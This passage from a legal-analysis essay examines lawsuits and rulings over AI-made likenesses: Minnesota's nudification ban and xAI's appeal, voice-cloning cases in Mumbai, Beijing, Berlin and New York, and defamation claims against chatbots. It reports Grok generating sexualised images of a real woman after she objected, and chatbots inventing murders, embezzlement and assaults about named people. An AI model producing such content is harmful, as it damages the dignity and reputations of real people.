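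xAI appealed the same day, and four weeks later, on 2 October, the Eighth Circuit granted it an injunction for the duration of the appeal, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. The order was a single sentence without reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

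The pause is surprising because the same court denied Christopher Kohls relief in February for waiting too long to challenge Minnesota's election deepfake law. When deciding whether to grant an injunction during an appeal, judges normally consider who is likely to win, so the order is weak evidence that the state will lose. The judges may have doubted the law, or they may only have thought Frank was too strict about a delay of less than three months.

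It is also unclear whether the order protects operators of other nudification apps. News reports describe the law as on hold, but xAI originally moved only for protection against enforcement "against xAI".

### What changed in Grok

The law had an effect before any court assessed it. Ticong reports that xAI said it had disabled nudification for users in Minnesota, added location controls to Grok Imagine, and increased its moderation of image-editing requests from the state by more than 10%.

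This seems inconsistent with xAI's statement to the appeals court that Grok Imagine already had "rigorous protections" against sexualised images of real people, which its policies forbid users to make. If the protections worked, there should have been little to disable. xAI could fairly reply that Minnesota's definition of "nudify" covers more than the company's own policy, including swimwear and bare male chests. But the change also shows that the feature can be disabled separately, and the state used this to argue that compliance would place little burden on xAI.

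The Amsterdam order depends on where the victim lives, but xAI's restriction in Minnesota applies only to users in the state. A man in Wisconsin could therefore still try the feature on a photograph of a woman in Minneapolis.

A model could follow the Minnesota ban more easily than most of the rules that courts and legislators have produced, because it would not have to establish consent or purpose. With an uploaded photograph, it would only have to compare what the person is wearing before and after the edit, and two careful people would usually agree on the result. The ban is harder to apply to male chests, swimming costumes and pictures made from text alone. A developer could handle these cases by refusing to undress anyone in an uploaded photograph and by drawing the sumo-wrestling governors as a cartoon, which would make the satire less realistic but preserve the joke.

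### St. Clair and the other claims for damages

Victims have also sued xAI. Ashley St. Clair, a writer and the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, filed her suit in New York in January 2026. She says that Grok produced sexualised pictures of her, including one based on a photograph taken when she was 14, and kept doing so after she objected. Her lawyers argue that Grok is a defective product and a public nuisance, and that xAI itself created the pictures, which would put them outside Section 230's protection.

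xAI moved the case to federal court and sued St. Clair in Texas, where it says its terms of service require users to bring their disputes. The opening fight was therefore about which court should hear her, and it left open whether xAI is responsible for the pictures. The terms raise a question of their own. St. Clair had an account on X, but most people whose photographs others feed into an image generator have never agreed to anything with the company that runs it.

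More suits had followed by August 2026. Five children brought a class action in California, two Arkansas families sued over images of their daughters, and a British member of parliament sued over fakes that showed her being drugged. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims, according to the Attorney General's Office.

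These plaintiffs avoid the main weakness of Minnesota's ban. The judge in St. Clair's case has to consider specific pictures of one woman who says she objected to them, not sumo wrestlers, surgeons or consenting couples. xAI can still raise the First Amendment, but it will have to explain why the amendment protects those pictures. But each victim has to discover the images, find a lawyer and sue after the harm has happened, which the women who testified in St Paul wanted to spare other people.

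## Cloned voices: rulings from Mumbai, Beijing, Berlin and New York

People whose voices a company has cloned also have to discover the copy before they can sue. Paul Lehrman, a voice actor in New York, heard a narrator who sounded exactly like him on a podcast about the Hollywood strikes. Judge Oetken (2025) recounts this in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, taking the facts from the complaint that Lehrman and another actor, Linnea Sage, filed against the AI voice-over company Lovo. In 2020 an anonymous customer on Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelancers, paid Lehrman $1,200 and promised to use his recordings only for research. Sage earned $400 for what her customer called test scripts for internal use. According to the complaint, both customers worked for Lovo, which sold clones of the two actors as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman" and told paying subscribers that they had full commercial rights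 to everything they generated.

The Beijing case also began with a paid recording session, which a dubbing artist surnamed Yin did for a media company. The media company passed the recording to a software company, which used it to build a text-to-speech product and sold the product to others. Another firm put it into its own app. According to a WIPO case summary, Yin noticed the voice in short online videos and traced it to the app.

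The defendant in the Berlin case ran a YouTube channel with 190,000 subscribers and used an AI voice in two videos that mocked the German government of the time. IPKat's *Berlin Regional Court indirectly exclaims ‘Yippee-ki-yay’ to AI-voice cloning* (2025) reports that the voice imitated Manfred Lehmann, who dubs Bruce Willis in German and had never dealt with the defendant.

Arijit Singh, one of India's most popular film singers, sued more than thirty defendants in the Bombay High Court in Mumbai. They included the operators of websites that turn any recording into his singing voice. He said that one platform held a data set of 456 of his songs for this purpose. Other defendants had posted video tutorials on cloning him, sold mugs with his face on them, or used his name to advertise a night at a pub.

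### The legal basis for a right to one's voice

China has the clearest statute. Article 1023 of its Civil Code extends the protection of a person's portrait to their voice, and Article 1019 forbids people to make or use a portrait without consent, or to forge one with information technology. The media company held the copyright in Yin's recording, but the Beijing Internet Court ruled that the company still needed her permission for an AI copy of her voice. National Law Review's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Designates Generative AI Case as Typical* (2025) translates the Supreme People's Court's account of the case, which ties the voice to personal dignity. The Supreme People's Court calls a case typical to signal that lower courts should decide similar cases the same way.

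No German statute mentions the voice. The Berlin judgment, LG Berlin II (2025), relies on the general right of personality and on a 1989 decision in which Hamburg judges applied that right against a person who had imitated a dead comedian's voice. The Berlin judges thought it made no difference that software had done the imitating in their case.

In *Arijit Singh v. Codible Ventures LLP* (2024), Justice Chagla relied mainly on the Delhi order for Anil Kapoor, which derives personality rights partly from Article 21. Singh had also invoked a performer's right under copyright law to stop distortions that harm the performer's reputation. SpicyIP's *[PART I] Synthetic Singers and Voice Theft* (2024) points out that the judge did not address this argument. It would have suited a singer because it does not depend on celebrity merchandise and endorsements.

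New York has no judge-made right of privacy. Its Civil Rights Law instead forbids using a living person's name, picture, likeness or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Lovo argued that legislators meant to leave out replicas of living people, because in 2021 they had added a provision on digital replicas of the dead. Judge Oetken disagreed. He reasoned that New York's highest court had already held in 2018 that a computer-generated image can count as a portrait, so the legislature did not need to add a provision for living people.

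The actors' federal claims mostly failed. Oetken accepted that a voice can work like a trademark, which tells buyers who made a product. But Lehrman and Sage sell their voices as a service, and the voices were the content of Lovo's recordings, not a sign of who had made them. Oetken compared the voices to the photographs of Babe Ruth in a baseball calendar, which the player's daughters could not stop under trademark law. Copyright protects a particular recording but not the sound of a voice, so a clone that reads new sentences copies nothing protected. The actors' lawyers, Pollock Cohen (2025), list one copyright claim that survived, along with claims for breach of contract and deceptive business practices.

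### Who has to recognise the voice

Under Justice Chagla's test, the claimant must be a celebrity, the public must be able to identify him from the unauthorised use, and the defendant must be using his identity for commercial gain. An unknown singer would fail this test no matter how exact the clone was, because he is not a celebrity. The public could easily identify Singh because the sites offered the voice under his name.

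Lehmann's case shows why fame is a poor starting point, since many Germans know his voice but not his name. The YouTuber argued that viewers would attribute the voice to the film star. The judges found this far-fetched, because everyone knows that the star is not German and that someone else dubs his films. They asked whether "a not insignificant part" of the audience could think that the star's dubbing actor had agreed to voice the videos. Some commenters had named Lehmann, though the judges did not require that. The defence also argued that Lehmann sounded different in the courtroom, and the judges replied that he speaks there in his normal voice. The right therefore protects a voice that an actor puts on for a role as well as his everyday voice.

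The Beijing judges asked whether the general public, or the public in the relevant field, could connect the AI voice with Yin by its timbre, intonation and pronunciation. Including the relevant field helps voice actors, whose customers are advertisers and producers. A court in Chengdu took a stricter view in December 2024, in a professional voice actor's lawsuit over an AI voice called "Meng Shuai". According to the intellectual-property firm Marks & Clerk, the actor submitted reports that put the similarity between 88% and 95%, while the company's reports put it at about 65%. The judges listened to both voices and heard a resemblance, but found that the general public would not associate the AI voice with the actor. They added that he had to tolerate similarity "within reasonable limits", but did not define those limits.

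Marks & Clerk criticise the judges for disregarding the actor's reports. But the two sides' figures differed by more than twenty points for the same pair of voices, so the judges had some reason to rely on their own listening instead. A better criticism is that the court did not make the company disclose its training data. The actor's case would have been much like Yin's if the company had used his recordings, but much weaker if another voice just happened to sound like his.

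Oetken was ruling only on whether the complaint could proceed, so he did not have to decide who must recognise the voices. People in the trade had declared that they recognised the actors, and Lovo had advertised its clones as "practically indistinguishable" from real voices. Using invented names did not help Lovo, since otherwise any company could escape the statute by renaming the person it had copied.

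### What the defendants had to do

Of the four courts, only Mumbai's ordered the makers of voice tools to stop. Justice Chagla held that offering a tool that converts any voice into a celebrity's without permission is itself a violation, whatever its users do with it. Earlier Indian orders had mostly dealt with people who made or posted particular fakes. Inc42's *Bombay HC Restrains AI Platforms From Unauthorised Cloning Of Arijit Singh’s Voice* lists the model-sharing site Hugging Face among the respondents, and the judge told the site's domain registrar to disclose who had registered its address.

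The tool makers could comply with part of the order by deleting the voice models that carried Singh's name. But the judge also forbade them to exploit his "vocal style and technique" and his manner of singing, for commercial gain "and/or otherwise". Many other singers perform soft romantic ballads in Hindi, and careful readers of the order would disagree about when a generated ballad was too much like his.

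Justice Chagla was more restrained about the tutorials. Singh's lawyer had argued that freedom of speech does not protect videos that teach people to clone a celebrity, but the judge let them stay online, provided that their makers edited out Singh's name, voice and image. Like the Delhi orders, this one was interim, and the judge made it without hearing the defendants. It was due to run until 3 September 2024, but the law firm Maheshwari & Co. reports that the same court cited it in September 2025, when ordering the removal of AI videos that used the cloned voice of the singer Asha Bhosle.

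In Beijing the products were already off the market, so the court ruled only on apologies and damages. Yin had asked for 600,000 yuan. The court ordered the media company and the software company to pay her 250,000 yuan, about $34,500 according to China Daily. The software company and the firm that had put the voice into its app had to apologise. The app firm owed no damages because it had bought the product at a reasonable price and reasonably believed that the seller had permission.

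The Berlin YouTuber also said that he had bought the voice, but he had to pay Lehmann anyway. Lehmann's claim was for unjust enrichment, which does not depend on fault. The YouTuber had used something that belonged to Lehmann and owed him its value. Nobody had shown that Lehmann had given the AI provider permission, so the provider had no right to sell the voice.

The judges set the fee by asking what reasonable parties would have agreed on for the use. A witness who had found Lehmann work for years called him the most booked advertising voice in Germany and said his fees for advertisements with pictures started at about €1,800 for limited use. The judges allowed €2,000 per video, which was all Lehmann had asked for, plus €1,155.80 in legal costs. The YouTuber had already promised not to use the voice again. A fee set this way is a weak deterrent, because someone who copies a voice and gets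 caught pays little more than someone who asks first. It also sets a price for a job Lehmann might have refused. The judges noted that viewers could have thought he supported the channel, whose shop sold "woke zero" T-shirts.

Lehrman and Sage have received nothing so far. They filed a revised complaint on 31 July 2025, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows AI lawsuits, and Lovo again asked Oetken to dismiss it. Lovo filed for bankruptcy before he could hold a hearing on that request, and he paused the case on 28 May 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788. Those liabilities are smaller than Yin's award and presumably leave out anything the actors might have won.

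### When speech defeats a publicity claim in America

Lovo did not invoke the First Amendment, and New York's statute does not cover newsworthy uses. The Berlin judges had to consider free expression. They accepted that the videos had some satirical content, but found that the satire was aimed at the government and that Lehmann's voice served only to attract viewers to the channel and its shop. They distinguished the case from advertisements that make fun of the celebrity they show, such as one in which the car-rental company Sixt joked about Oskar Lafontaine's resignation as finance minister. Germany's highest civil court had rejected Lafontaine's claim for a fee.

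American judges lack a single test for this. The US Supreme Court has decided only one right-of-publicity case, *Zacchini*, which a human cannonball won by five votes to four. His act lasted about 15 seconds, and a television station had shown all of it on the news. The majority thought this threatened his living, because people who had seen the entire act at home had less reason to buy a ticket. The station remained free to report that he was performing at the fair. The dissenters would have protected ordinary news coverage unless it was a pretext for commercial exploitation.

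The case left open how to treat works that use a celebrity's likeness but add something of their own. In *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup* (2001), the California Supreme Court ruled against an artist who sold prints and T-shirts of his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges, a comedy trio. Under the court's *transformative-use test*, judges ask whether a work adds enough creative expression to be more than a celebrity's likeness or imitation. Saderup's drawing took skill, but it was a conventional portrait whose value came mainly from the Stooges' fame.

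Two years later, in *Winter v. DC Comics*, the same court ruled for a publisher. The rock musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter had sued over a comic with half-human, half-worm villains named Johnny and Edgar Autumn. Fans who wanted a picture of the brothers were unlikely to buy the comic as a substitute.

Most cloned voices would fail the test, as Saderup's work did. In 2011 a Californian appeals court applied it to a music game with realistic avatars of the band No Doubt, which players could make perform other artists' songs. The court sided with the band because the avatars did what the band was famous for. A website that makes Singh's voice sing anything a user uploads is in nearly the same position. The test is harder to apply to political satire, because a satirist may want an exact voice and put all the creativity into the words. In Christopher Kohls's Harris video, a judge would find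 little transformation in the voice but plenty in the script.

### Laws that would cover everyone

Denmark's 2025 proposal to protect people's appearance and voice through copyright law would create a broader right. Claimants would not need to be famous or to prove that the publisher made money. They could demand removal, and platforms that ignored them would risk penalties. The government promised that parody and satire would remain lawful, and planned for the law to take effect on 31 March 2026. The survey *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* describes the law as a proposal.

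Copyright law is an odd place for such a right because it exists to reward people for creating works, and people don't create their own faces. Copyrights can also be sold, so if a voice becomes something like a copyright, an employer or a record company may ask for it in a contract. The Danish plan targets publication, so it would not help someone if a harasser played a clone of her voice only to her. A small country can also do little about an uploader abroad except put pressure on the platform.

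In the United States, a bipartisan group of senators introduced the NO FAKES Act in 2024 and again in April 2025. It would give everyone a federal right over highly realistic digital replicas of their voice and appearance. Victims could sue anyone who publishes a replica without permission or offers a product designed primarily to make such replicas. That would probably cover a site that offers a menu of singers' voices, but not an ordinary text-to-speech service. Platforms would have to take down reported replicas and use software to find copies. The bill exempts news, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody. Because it classifies the new right as intellectual property, Section 230 would not shield platforms from claims, so the bill would avoid the problem that defeated California's AB 2655. The bill lapses if Congress has not passed it by 3 January 2027, when the current term ends.

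Actors' unions, record labels, YouTube and OpenAI support the bill. The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposes it, partly because software that matches voices cannot tell whether a clip is parody, so the parody exemption may do little for a satirist whose clip a filter has already removed. It has also criticised a provision that would make it easier to identify anonymous users. Another concern is that, although the bill limits the length of licences, a young actor with little bargaining power might still sign away control over a digital double for years.

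### Three voices that test the rule

All these rulings and bills suggest that an AI model should not imitate a recognisable voice without consent, but this rule is harder to apply than it looks.

A deliberate soundalike is usually unlawful if it is used to sell something. In 1988 a US federal appeals court allowed Bette Midler to sue Ford, whose advertising agency had hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her in a commercial. A model can easily refuse a user who asks for "the German Bruce Willis". But the Berlin YouTuber said he had only wanted a heroic voice and had taken one the software suggested. The model could not have detected a problem from such a request. The company that put the voice in its catalogue was better placed to do so, because it could have checked whose recordings the voice came from.

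The rule as worded would block an ordinary voice that resembles a famous one, and it should not. In May 2024 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT voice called Sky after the actress Scarlett Johansson, who had declined to voice the product, complained that it sounded like her. OpenAI said it had hired a different actress, who was speaking in her natural voice. If that is right, the rule would let Johansson decide whether another woman may earn a living with her own voice. Oetken rejected the trademark claim partly because it would have let Lehrman sue a newcomer who happened to sound like him. A company can still do wrong by choosing an actor because she resembles a star, but the evidence for that is in its emails and casting notes, which a model would not see.

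An impressionist's parody is the hardest of these to fit under the rule. Parody gets strong protection in the United States, and the Berlin judges might have decided differently if the videos had mocked Lehmann or Willis. They left open whether freedom of art could ever protect a cloned voice that people take for the real speaker. Human impressionists rarely cause that confusion, because they exaggerate and the audience knows who is performing. A clone doesn't exaggerate or make clear that it is an imitation unless someone designs it to. A model could therefore offer an obviously exaggerated impression of a public figure, much as it could offer a cartoon instead of a realistic video. But listeners will disagree about how much exaggeration is enough, and some satirists will want the exact voice and would have to hire a human impressionist.

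A more usable rule would depend on where the voice comes from rather than how it sounds: "Do not clone a voice from someone's recordings, or imitate a named person realistically, unless that person has agreed to it." People would rarely disagree about whether a user had uploaded a recording or typed a name. To check consent, a provider can ask the speaker to read a newly written sentence aloud, so that an old recording can't be used instead. The speaker must also consent to cloning, not just to being recorded. Yin, Lehrman and Sage had all willingly recorded their voices for money, but none of them had agreed to a system that could generate new speech in their voices.

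## False statements about real people: Hamburg, Norway and Georgia

A chatbot can ruin someone's reputation in one sentence, without copying a face or a voice. In most disputes over pictures and voices, somebody asked for the depiction, and a developer could have told the model to refuse. False text often answers an innocent question, such as "Who is this man?" The user and the developer both want a true answer, but the system describes a crime that never happened. Courts and regulators then have to decide who is responsible for a falsehood that nobody intended.

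### Grok on Campact's funding

On 6 August 2025 Grok's account on X replied to a German user with a list of organisations that supposedly depended heavily on state funding. One was Campact, an association that runs political campaigns. Grok claimed that a high share of Campact's money came from the federal government, citing the television news programme *Tagesschau* and Bundestag reports. Campact denies receiving any state money, directly or indirectly. heise online's *LG Hamburg* points out that it does not even have tax-privileged status.

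On 23 September Campact obtained an interim injunction from the Hamburg Regional Court (LG Hamburg, 2025). It forbids xAI to repeat the claim, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The judges held no hearing. In German law, whoever makes a factual claim that damages someone's reputation has to show that it is true, and the judges thought this claim was damaging in its context. xAI had the chance to reply but offered nothing on whether the claim was true, so the court treated it as untrue.

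They also thought readers would not discount the post for having been written by software, because Grok presents its answers as based on facts, which gives them extra credibility. xAI was responsible for the post because it had made the statements its own by presenting them on an account it runs. In German law, a company that adopts a statement is responsible for it from the start, as a newspaper is for its own articles. As a mere host, Meta had to act only after Eckart von Hirschhausen notified it.

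The reasoning is only a few sentences long, and xAI did not contest the facts. The reasoning also relies on the public account, and a private conversation with a chatbot involves no such account.

Campact's right is narrower than an individual's. An association has no human dignity, so the Hamburg judges left out Article 1 of the Basic Law, one of the two usual bases of the general right of personality. They combined the other, Article 2(1), with Article 19(3), which extends basic rights to domestic organisations as far as the nature of each right allows. An association can therefore defend its public standing, but it has no intimate life to protect and no core of dignity exempt from balancing. It also cannot use the GDPR, which protects only natural persons. These limits did not affect the result, because organisations, like people, do not have to tolerate damaging false statements of fact.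 They would have mattered if Grok had made a harmless mistake, such as giving the wrong founding year. Campact could hardly have sued over that, while an individual can demand the correction of a wrong date of birth.

### A Munich publisher and somebody else's scams

Google defended the next German case much more vigorously. When users typed the name of a Munich publisher's online shop into Google, it suggested adding the word *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"). According to LG München I (2026), an interim judgment of 28 May, the search then produced an "AI Overview", a generated summary above the ordinary results. The summary began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It also linked the publisher to unconnected companies, and listed subscription traps and invoices for telephone calls that never took place. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning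 about someone else.

Google argued that it only displays other people's information, that the links let readers check it, and that it should have to act only when someone reports an obvious violation. The court disagreed because the Overview had its own wording and structure and contained accusations that appeared on none of the linked pages. The publisher could not have sued the owners of those pages, who had never made the accusations, so it would have had nobody to sue if Google were not liable.

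The court also thought Google could check each summary without contacting anyone, by comparing it with the pages it is based on. The links did not help Google, because readers who could disprove a statement with further research have still read it. The court added that the summary would be of little use if everyone knew they had to open every link.

Under German law, a court can order Google to stop without finding it at fault, as long as Google caused the interference and there is a risk that it will do so again. The court still weighed Google's freedom of opinion, since "known for dubious business practices" is partly a judgement. It gave that freedom little weight because the judgement came from an algorithm rather than a person's conviction and rested on false facts.

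The publisher lost on two points. First, it failed to disprove the claim that it worked with a certain debt-collection company, and it bore the burden of proof because the claim was not damaging. Second, it objected to an accusation that the Overviews did not contain but that readers might infer, and the court refused to hold Google responsible for every conclusion a reader could draw.

By the time of the judgment, Google's Overview had changed and warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. The court still issued the ban because Google had not given a binding promise and could not rule out the old text returning. Google intends to appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

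### The man who asked ChatGPT about himself

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who was not a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* quotes the answer, which described two boys, aged 7 and 10, found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. TechCrunch's *ChatGPT hit with privacy complaint over defamatory hallucinations* (2025) reports that ChatGPT said Holmen was their father, had murdered them and had been sentenced to 21 years in prison. Nobody has ever accused him of a crime. ChatGPT got some details right, including the approximate age gap between his real sons, which made the story more frightening.

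The Vienna-based privacy group noyb complained on his behalf to the Norwegian data-protection authority. The complaint, noyb (2025), relies on Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, the law that turns the EU Charter's privacy rights into duties for companies. The article requires personal data to be accurate and the company to take every reasonable step to correct or erase wrong data without delay. noyb wanted the authority to make OpenAI delete the output, adjust its model and pay a fine.

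Holmen would have had a weak case in defamation law, which requires that someone other than the victim received the statement, because as far as anyone knows only he saw this one. He told Euronews that he was most afraid that someone could read the answer and believe it, since some people think "there is no smoke without fire". Under the accuracy rule, he does not have to show that anyone else read it, that he suffered a loss or that OpenAI was careless.

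OpenAI replied that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT, and that online search had since made it more accurate. Search probably helps with a question about Holmen, because it finds no murder. It does not prevent errors like the one in the Munich case, where the system searched and then attributed the results to the wrong company.

European regulators have moved slowly. When Holmen complained in March 2025, the Polish authority had still not decided a complaint about ChatGPT that it had been investigating since September 2023. The Irish authority was still handling a complaint it had taken over from Austria, which noyb had filed in 2024 about a public figure's wrong date of birth. A joint taskforce of the authorities did address one defence in May 2024, finding that telling users about ChatGPT's errors is useful but does not satisfy the accuracy rule.

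### Why OpenAI won in Georgia

Warnings to users mattered much more in the American case. Mark Walters hosts a radio programme on gun rights. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist for the website AmmoLand, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group with which both men had ties. According to ABA Journal, ChatGPT first answered that it could not open the link he gave it. After further questions it produced a summary in which Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters had no part in the lawsuit. Riehl found out within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false and never published it.

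Walters sued OpenAI. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* recounts that Judge Tracie Cason initially let the case go ahead without giving reasons. She ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, and each of her grounds would have been enough by itself. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes her order at length.

1. **No statement of fact.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as stating "actual facts". He knew from experience that ChatGPT invents things, had seen repeated disclaimers, and knew that its information ended before the lawsuit began. He also did not believe it.
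2. **No fault.** Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. He argued that it was negligent to release a system that the company knew would make mistakes. Cason answered that this "would impose a standard of strict liability, not negligence", since no amount of care could then protect a developer. She also treated Walters as a public figure, who needed to prove actual malice, and OpenAI's expert had described its efforts to reduce errors as industry-leading. Walters did not contradict the expert.
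3. **No damages.** Walters admitted that he had suffered no loss. He could not claim punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction, and he could not rely on presumed damages without actual malice, because the accusation concerned a public matter.

The first ground assumes an unusually sceptical reader. A landlord who asks ChatGPT about a prospective tenant may not know that it invents answers. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* therefore calls the grounds narrow, and lists as harder cases users who are unaware of the risk, falsehoods that reach millions of people, and companies that ignore repeated warnings. Goldman thinks Walters should never have sued, but sees a broader danger in the ruling, because every such lawsuit fails if disclaimers are enough. It is also awkward if the largest company in effect sets its own standard of care.

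### Fault in America, accuracy in Europe

Holmen and Walters complained of the same kind of error, but the test in American law was what the speaker knew, while in European law it was whether the statement was accurate. The American test comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). In 1960 the newspaper printed an advertisement supporting civil-rights protesters in Montgomery, Alabama, which contained small mistakes, for instance about which song the students had sung. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police, sued, and a jury awarded him $500,000. The Supreme Court set the award aside and adopted the actual-malice rule, which protects some false statements. It reasoned that people who criticise officials will inevitably get things wrong, and that if they had to guarantee every fact, they would also keep quiet about things that are true.

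In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) the Court dealt with people who are not famous. A magazine of the far-right John Birch Society had falsely called Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, a communist with a criminal record. The Court held that private people deserve more protection, since they have not sought attention and have fewer ways to reply. A state may let them win by proving only negligence, but it may not impose liability without fault. Without actual malice they also have to prove their loss. (Later judges relaxed this for purely private matters.)

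Data-protection law was first designed for stored records. A wrong entry in a credit file does the same damage whether or not the clerk was careless, and correcting it costs the company very little. The GDPR therefore gives people a right to have errors corrected regardless of fault, and fault matters only when a regulator decides on a fine. There was no concern that correcting these records would deter credit agencies from expressing opinions.

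Neither approach suits a language model. *Sullivan* requires a person who knew that the statement was false or seriously doubted it. A model generates text by predicting one word after another and has nothing that a court could treat as a belief about Walters, and no employee of OpenAI had read the sentence before Riehl did. A company could therefore escape liability under this test by never reading its model's outputs. The GDPR is written as if there were a record to correct, but ChatGPT had no entry for Holmen that listed him as a murderer. The answer came from billions of numerical weights that also produce its answers on other subjects, and the same question a minute later might have produced a different story. Hamburg's data-protection commissioner argued in 2024 that language models store no personal data, so people could demand the correction of outputs but not of the model. Later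 that year the EU's data-protection board rejected this as a general rule and said that some models may contain personal data and others may not.

The German courts avoid both problems because they can order a company to stop if a sentence is false and the company is responsible for it. But this approach doesn't give developers the room for honest mistakes that *Sullivan* gives speakers. The Munich court considered requiring notice first but did not need to decide, because the publisher had written to Google twice. A duty that starts with such a notice would be a sensible compromise, because the company would have the knowledge that matters under American law and would have to correct the kind of error that European law addresses.

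### American claimants with better evidence

Later American claimants have tried to fill the gaps in Walters's case. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, customers of Wolf River Electric cancelled contracts in late 2024 after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales. There had never been such a lawsuit. Wolf River sued Google in March 2025. Unlike Walters, it can point to readers who believed the false statement, as well as to lost business.

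Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, can point to warnings. He first sued Meta, whose AI had placed him at the US Capitol riot on 6 January 2021. *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on* reports that Meta settled in August 2025 and hired him as an adviser on political bias. At that time no American court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot.

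He then sued Google for $15 million. Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the suit, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, on 24 July 2026. Starbuck had complained publicly in 2023 about Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, and had written to the company's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. He listed 22 statements from the ten weeks after those letters. They included several accusations of sexual assault and claims that he had been convicted of violating a restraining order, had harassed an ex-wife who does not exist, and had pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. Google did not argue that any of this was true.

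Adams distinguished *Walters* because Cason had decided it on evidence, while Starbuck only had to show that he might succeed. Delaware law does not require the reader to have believed the statement, and the court did not yet have evidence of what Google's disclaimers said or who had seen them. To establish actual malice, Starbuck must eventually prove the state of mind of the people responsible for the output. Adams would not rule out that the legal department was among them, or that it had passed Starbuck's letters on to people who could have acted.

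Starbuck also relied on the chatbot's output about itself. According to that output, 2,843,917 users had received false statements about him, and Google had deliberately biased the chatbot against people its executives disliked. The judge called the second theory "sensational", a word Calvert (2026) repeats in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*. Adams accepted both claims for now because the rules at this stage required her to. Both claims are poor evidence, because a chatbot does not normally have access to counts of other users' conversations or to its makers' motives. This one had also invented an ex-wife, so it could have invented these claims too. The letters are a far better argument, because someone at Google presumably read them.

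James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story the television series *Black Bird* dramatised, has sued Google in Illinois. He alleges that Google's AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. The mistake looks like a mix-up with Larry Hall, the suspected serial killer whom Keene befriended in prison for the FBI. In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the suit proceed. In an amended complaint of 14 October, Keene says false answers kept appearing until late September, long after he had told Google about them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

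### Block the name, filter the claim or retrain

None of these courts told a company how to stop its model from repeating a falsehood. There are a few ways to do it, but each also removes some true information.

The crudest remedy is to block the name. In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, learned that ChatGPT described him as guilty in a bribery scandal, when in fact he had reported the bribery. He threatened to sue, and in late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write his name. It did the same with a few others, including the law professor Jonathan Turley, whom it had falsely linked to sexual harassment. Software can apply such a rule perfectly, and readers would never disagree about whether an output broke it. But nobody could then use ChatGPT to learn that Hood had exposed the scandal, which is what he deserves to be known for. A block also affects everyone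 with the same name, and a dishonest politician would want one. OpenAI seems to have had nothing more precise in 2024. It told the public figure in noyb's Austrian case that it could not suppress his wrong date of birth without suppressing everything else about him.

Filtering only the claim blocks much less. For Campact, the instruction would be "Do not state that Campact receives government money", which leaves everything else about the group available. A list of forbidden words cannot enforce this instruction. A second model would have to compare the meaning of each answer with the banned claim, in every language, and still let through "Campact denies receiving government money" and an account of the lawsuit itself. If Campact accepted a federal grant next year, the filter would block a true statement until someone remembered to remove it. With thousands of such filters, some would certainly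 be out of date.

noyb asked for a form of retraining, but a developer cannot retrain a large model from scratch for every complaint. Researchers have therefore worked on *unlearning*, which adjusts an existing model until it behaves as though it had never seen certain data. TOFU, a benchmark from 2024, taught models facts about 200 invented authors and then tried to make them forget some of them. None of the methods it compared worked well, and making a model forget more tended to damage the knowledge it should have kept. Unlearning also seems unsuited to Holmen's case. No document called him a murderer, so there was nothing false to forget, and unlearning the few true facts about him would leave the model with even less information when someone asked for his life story.

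Adding information is more promising. Google's revised Overview, for example, included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious entity that has a similar name. This kind of correction removes no true information. But it can only follow a complaint, and most people will never find out what a chatbot has told others about them.

A general rule would help them too: "Do not state that a named person or organisation committed or faced an accusation of serious wrongdoing, unless a source retrieved for this answer says so about that same person or organisation." To apply this rule, a model needs only its own sentence and the source, and it has both. Careful readers would usually agree on whether the source supports the sentence, and the Munich court thought Google could make the same comparison. The rule would have stopped the stories about Holmen and Walters and the Overview about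 the publisher. It might not have stopped the claim about Campact, because careful readers could disagree on whether accepting public money is wrongdoing.

This rule also has drawbacks. A model without internet access could no longer answer questions about notorious murderers from its training data, unless the developer made an exception for well-known cases. True accusations printed only in a small local newspaper would often disappear from answers, which could hurt a dishonest builder's next customer. Some companies will go further than any court requires. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, expects answer engines to stop naming businesses that they could confuse with others. This is only a prediction by a commentator on search marketing, but it resembles the self-censorship that the judges in *Sullivan* feared, except that it would mainly hurt small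 companies with common names.

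## People who have died and people who never existed

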